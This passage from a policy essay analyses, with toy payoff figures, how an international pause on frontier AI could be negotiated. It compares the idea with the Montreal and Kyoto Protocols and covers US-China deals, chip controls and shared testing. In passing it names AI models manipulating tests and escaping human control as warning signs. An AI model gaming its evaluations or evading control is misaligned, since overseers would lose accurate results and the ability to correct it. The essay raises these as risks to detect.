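Paying the United States to join would be awkward. Rich countries have often paid poorer ones to join environmental treaties, but here much poorer countries would be paying a rich one. A fund that compensated companies for stopping dangerous work might also encourage them to start such work or exaggerate its value. Other governments could offer something besides money, such as guaranteed access to their markets or an end to technology taxes that Washington dislikes.

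### Why a small country might stay out

In the example, a small country gains 30 if the United States and China pause, whether or not it joins them. Joining costs it 1.25 for its own pause and about 5 for the payment, so each of the eight countries would prefer that the other seven pay.

The others could often manage without it. Seven countries could repay the United States at about 5.71 each. Even two could do it at 20 each, which would leave each of them 8.75 ahead. One country could not, because its net gain of 28.75 is less than 40 even with China's whole gain of 10 added. So six of the eight could drop out, and the last two would have reason to pay, since neither could then leave without ending the pause. This is a small example of Barrett's result, since far fewer countries will pay than benefit. No country wants to be one of the two, and the pause may never start while each waits for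 the others.

A minimum participation clause could help. If the pause took effect only when all ten countries had joined and paid, a country that stayed out would get nothing instead of almost 24. But the other nine would still gain by going ahead without that country, so they would be tempted to waive the clause. A government that expected this could safely stay out.

A small country could also make money by staying out of the pause. Companies that could no longer train models in California might rent computers in that country, and some of their researchers might move there. If this work earned the country 3, the country would be 9.25 better off outside the treaty than inside it.

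Economists call this shift leakage. It usually cancels part of the benefit of a climate treaty, but it could cancel all of the benefit of a pause, because a single dangerous model built in the host country could do the harm that everyone else had paused to prevent. The host would then lose its own 30, so a careful government would refuse the work, but a less careful one might assume that the few projects it hosted were harmless.

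The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement that Scher and colleagues published, adds that so few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful of emigrants could matter. It also thinks small countries would hesitate to join because watching countries outside the agreement would be expensive relative to their economies, and they have smaller intelligence services to start with.

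### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans and which destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the mid-1970s the United States used nearly half of the world's CFCs, and an American company, DuPont, was the largest producer. Yet the United States pressed for stricter limits than most of Europe wanted.

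*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) explains this mainly by American self-interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost, so it did not need to be paid or threatened to make them. It wanted a treaty mainly because other countries' cuts would more than double its own benefits.

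DuPont took longer to persuade. After two chemists warned in 1974 of a link between chlorine and ozone loss, a DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the link was "purely speculative". In 1986 the company endorsed an international freeze. Sunstein finds its reasons unclear, but thinks public relations mattered and American producers saw a chance to sell substitutes. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible to join, so that production would not move to those that stayed out.

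Britain's position then was like that of the United States today. It was home to another large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, and earned a good deal from exporting CFCs. Its government helped lead the opposition to controls and questioned the science. It later changed its mind, partly because British industry had begun to see that it could profit from substitutes.

The protocol's rules also helped. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to cover their costs, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. According to Barrett, they never had to use this ban, because the threat was enough. Almost every country joined, and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95 per cent.

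### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The United States signed it in 1998 but never ratified it. Before the negotiations ended, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. The protocol did exempt them, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

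Sunstein cites an influential estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that, if industrialised countries could trade permits with one another, the cost would be $325 billion to the United States and $217 billion to the world as a whole. The American figure is higher because some countries, especially Russia, would have made money by selling permits. Prominent studies at the time suggested that the United States would lose on balance even if every member kept its promises, as it does in the example before any payment.

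| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated cost to the US** | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| **Estimated benefit to the US** | $3,575 billion | Less than the cost |
| **Developing countries** | Delayed limits, with payments | No limits |
| **Trade with non-members** | Ban on trade in the chemicals | No restrictions |
| **US decision** | Ratified with a unanimous Senate vote | Signed but never ratified |

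Other countries went ahead with Kyoto, but the American departure weakened it. The protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions had ratified it. The United States had produced about 36 per cent of those emissions, so after it left, the protocol could not take effect without Russia and would have struggled to do so without Japan. Canada and Japan, which worried about losing industry to countries without limits, insisted on generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. Russia's target, 100 per cent of its 1990 emissions, was set when its emissions had already fallen to about 70 per cent of that level.

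Kyoto's penalties were also weak. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But it could cancel the penalty by demanding a looser limit for that period before agreeing to take part. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its target, and its government had given up on meeting the target.

Barrett contrasts this with a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that broke WTO rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. The threat was believable because the steel tariffs had harmed the EU itself and the rules allowed it to retaliate.

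In an editors' summary of a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, the lawyer Daniel Magraw objects that ozone loss and climate change differ more than Sunstein allows, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. A commenter on The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* adds that national totals are a limited guide to American politics. A small industry that expects heavy losses may lobby harder than a large public that expects modest gains. Sunstein's account partly supports this, since the treaty became much easier to conclude once DuPont, the largest producer, stopped resisting it.

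### Where AI differs from both

The case for an AI pause rests on weaker evidence than the case for the Montreal Protocol did. In 1985 scientists reported that about 40 per cent of the ozone over Antarctica had disappeared since 1957, and anyone could picture the hole. Nobody can measure the chance that a future model will escape human control, so governments will disagree much more about what a pause is worth.

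AI companies also have no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. A refrigerator that uses a different chemical still keeps food cold, but a developer that stops training a model has nothing comparable to sell instead. A company that was unusually good at making models safe might gain from rules that its competitors found hard to meet. That could be one reason some developers want a slower pace, though it would not make them want a complete stop.

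The United States would also gain much less from pausing on its own than it did from cutting CFCs on its own. Every tonne of CFCs that Americans did not release helped protect the ozone layer, whatever other countries did. If American companies stopped AI development for a year, Chinese companies might take the lead.

A pause in AI development would need far fewer countries to agree than a climate agreement does. Greenhouse gases come from every economy in the world, but nearly all of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. By Barrett's reasoning, two governments should find it easier to keep an agreement than two hundred. But the United States and China are military rivals, and each may care less about its own gains from a pause than about whether the other gains more.

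The other large difference is the time available. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to come into force. Amodei's warning about hijacked computers concerned a risk six to twelve months away. Negotiators might still start with modest limits and tighten them often, as the Montreal Protocol's members did. They had adjusted or amended the treaty seven times by 1998, and any compute threshold would need revising even more often.

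### An agreement between the United States and China first

Scher and colleagues would start with an agreement between the United States and China because they have most of the power over AI and a few parties can respond faster than many. Each country would also gather its own intelligence on the other, so neither would have to rely entirely on a neutral agency.

In the example, this approach still leaves the United States 40 short. China could contribute at most 10 before it too preferred to stay out, so the two governments would have to value the avoided harm more highly or bring in other countries to pay.

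Mistrust makes the problem worse. Suppose China would gain 10 from an honest pause but could gain 15 by secretly continuing while the United States paused. If the chance of being caught were *p* and the penalty *F*, cheating would be worth 15 − *p* × *F*, so China would do better to comply only if *p* × *F* were above 5. The penalty would have to be more than 10 if the chance of being caught were one in two, and more than 20 if it were one in four.

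*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies the same logic. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid. They would choose warning signs in advance, and specified kinds of development would slow or stop when those signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it. Neither side would have to trust the other as long as cheating was likely enough to be detected and the consequences were serious enough to deter it.

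Wagman's possible warning signs include AI doing more AI research by itself, models getting better at manipulating tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. Some would be easier for a rival to check than others. A foreign government may notice a huge new data centre from its electricity use, but only someone inside the company can see how a model behaves in a test. The level at which a sign triggers a pause would also be contentious. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code by June 2026, so a limit on automated research might require a pause on the day the agreement took effect.

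The injured country could always punish a violation by resuming its own development. This threat is believable because the country would want to resume anyway. But resuming would end the pause, so it is a poor response to a small or doubtful violation. The two governments would also need milder penalties, such as extra inspections or a temporary cut in chip sales.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, suggests that the United States and China could promise that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share what it gained. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. The paper adds that the countries would have to make the promise early, because one that already has superintelligence has no reason to share.

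That bargain depends on both sides being unsure who will win. An American president who believed his country had a 90 per cent chance of winning would demand most of the benefits, and Trump is confident that America is ahead. A promise to share would also be hard to enforce against a winner that had become far more powerful than everyone else.

### How an agreement would treat non-members

An agreement between the two powers would then have to deal with the countries outside it. Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal, members would offer these countries technical help and supervised use of members' computers for beneficial projects, and would pay part of poorer countries' monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of AI services from those countries.

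Control of chips is the most convincing part of this plan. Because the supply chain is narrow, a coalition that included the United States, China and their close partners could keep most advanced chips from a country that wanted to host AI work displaced by the pause, and existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, which would make it harder for a laboratory to move abroad.

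The plan becomes much more dangerous if a country defies these limits. It would allow members to escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware, including in countries that never signed. The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to dangerous programmes, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. An attack on a data centre could also start a war over a project whose danger the attackers had misjudged.

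Many countries would object to two governments making rules for everyone. Barrett recalls that when Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, countries without a seat were angry that a small group was taking up a question they thought belonged to the General Assembly. Giving some chip-making countries, or some poorer countries, seats on the agreement's council might reduce this resentment, though each new member would slow decisions.

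### A coalition without the United States

Other governments could start without waiting for the United States. In the example, their coalition would prevent no harm by itself. It would help only if it persuaded the United States to join, by rewarding it for joining or penalizing it for staying out. For instance, a payment of 25 and a trade loss of more than 15 would together outweigh the loss of 40.

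Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a trade rule that could serve this purpose, although they did not propose leaving the United States out. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country regulated AI to an agreed standard. It would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Members would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

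Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls below international standards. Trager and colleagues would go further by requiring each member to enforce the import ban as a condition of its own certification. Members would then punish a country that breaks the rules by default, whereas governments normally have to make a special effort to do so.

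GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan, suggests that the regime could begin with "just a few major players". Trager and colleagues see a risk in this, because if one or two important markets left, many others could follow. The United States is such a market, so a coalition that began without it would be fragile.

The import ban would also be very hard to apply to American AI. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped the idea after experts found it impracticable. Customs officers would face the same difficulty with a car part designed with the help of an American model. They could block a few AI services by name, but they could not trace every use of AI in making a product.

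A ban would also harm the countries that imposed it. If each of the eight countries lost 10 by giving up American AI, they would do better to pay the United States just over 5 each. Barrett points out that threats often become less believable as they become more severe, and Washington would probably doubt that European or Asian governments would cut off models their own companies depended on.

Restrictions on chips would hurt the United States more, since its developers rely on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle stop American companies from expanding, but all three would lose their best customers, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. Existing alliances also make such restrictions less likely. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies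 and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

A coalition without the United States could still prepare a treaty for a later American government. Its members could sign an agreement that bound nobody until both the United States and China had ratified it. They would give up almost nothing by signing, and they would avoid the mistake of the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect without the largest emitter. But the agreement might never take effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

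The trade rule of Trager and colleagues would be more useful once the United States and China had joined. A small country that hosted displaced work would then risk losing access to the world's two largest economies, a far bigger loss than the 9.25 it could gain in the example. The organisation could also monitor companies for poorer countries, which could then meet the standard without building their own AI safety institutes.

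The United States would also care how the organisation made its decisions. Trager and colleagues note that powerful states may refuse to join a body in which they have no special influence, and suggest giving them weighted votes or permanent seats. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would guarantee seats for the United States and China and partly answer Trump's complaint about a "globalist scheme", but it would give other countries less reason to trust the result.

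### Shared testing without a binding pause

The least demanding option is for governments to test models together without promising to stop any of them. The Network already does some of this, and many of the leaders who called for mandatory testing in September 2026 would probably accept it. Scholefield and colleagues also treat existing cooperation between institutes as something a treaty could build on.

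Testing together is easier than pausing because a common method is more useful to each government when others use it too. A country that adopts a common test can compare its results with everyone else's and has little to gain by inventing a different one. A 2021 lecture at Ruhr University Bochum, summarising a 2016 paper by Barrett, makes the general point that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily but find it fairly easy to coordinate.

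Even if many countries joined a network of institutes, it could have little effect on what companies build, because testing AI systems does not stop their development. Almost every country joined the 1992 UN climate convention, and Barrett describes compliance with it as perfect, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. Governments might even cite the network as a reason not to do more.

Shared evidence did help to bring about the Montreal Protocol, however, by changing what American officials thought their own country had to lose. In 1986 a group led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization reviewed the science and concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause large losses of ozone. The Reagan administration had been divided over controls. A study by the president's economic advisers then found that the benefits of controls far outweighed the costs.

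AI tests could do the same. If they led the United States to value the avoided harm at 80 instead of 30, it would join the pause in the example without payment. But honest tests could also show less danger than people feared. If the American estimate fell to 20, the eight would have to pay more than 6.25 each instead of just over 5.

The administration could dismiss a warning based on AISI's tests as foreign interference, but a similar finding by the US centre, or by American and British staff working together, would be harder to ignore. Other governments therefore have a good reason to want the American centre to have more money and independence, even though they have no control over it.

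Governments could make shared testing more useful by agreeing in advance which results would alarm them. They could use Wagman's warning signs without committing to pause. If a model later produced one of those results, each government would have to explain publicly what it intended to do, and a president who let development continue could not easily claim that nobody had defined the danger beforehand.
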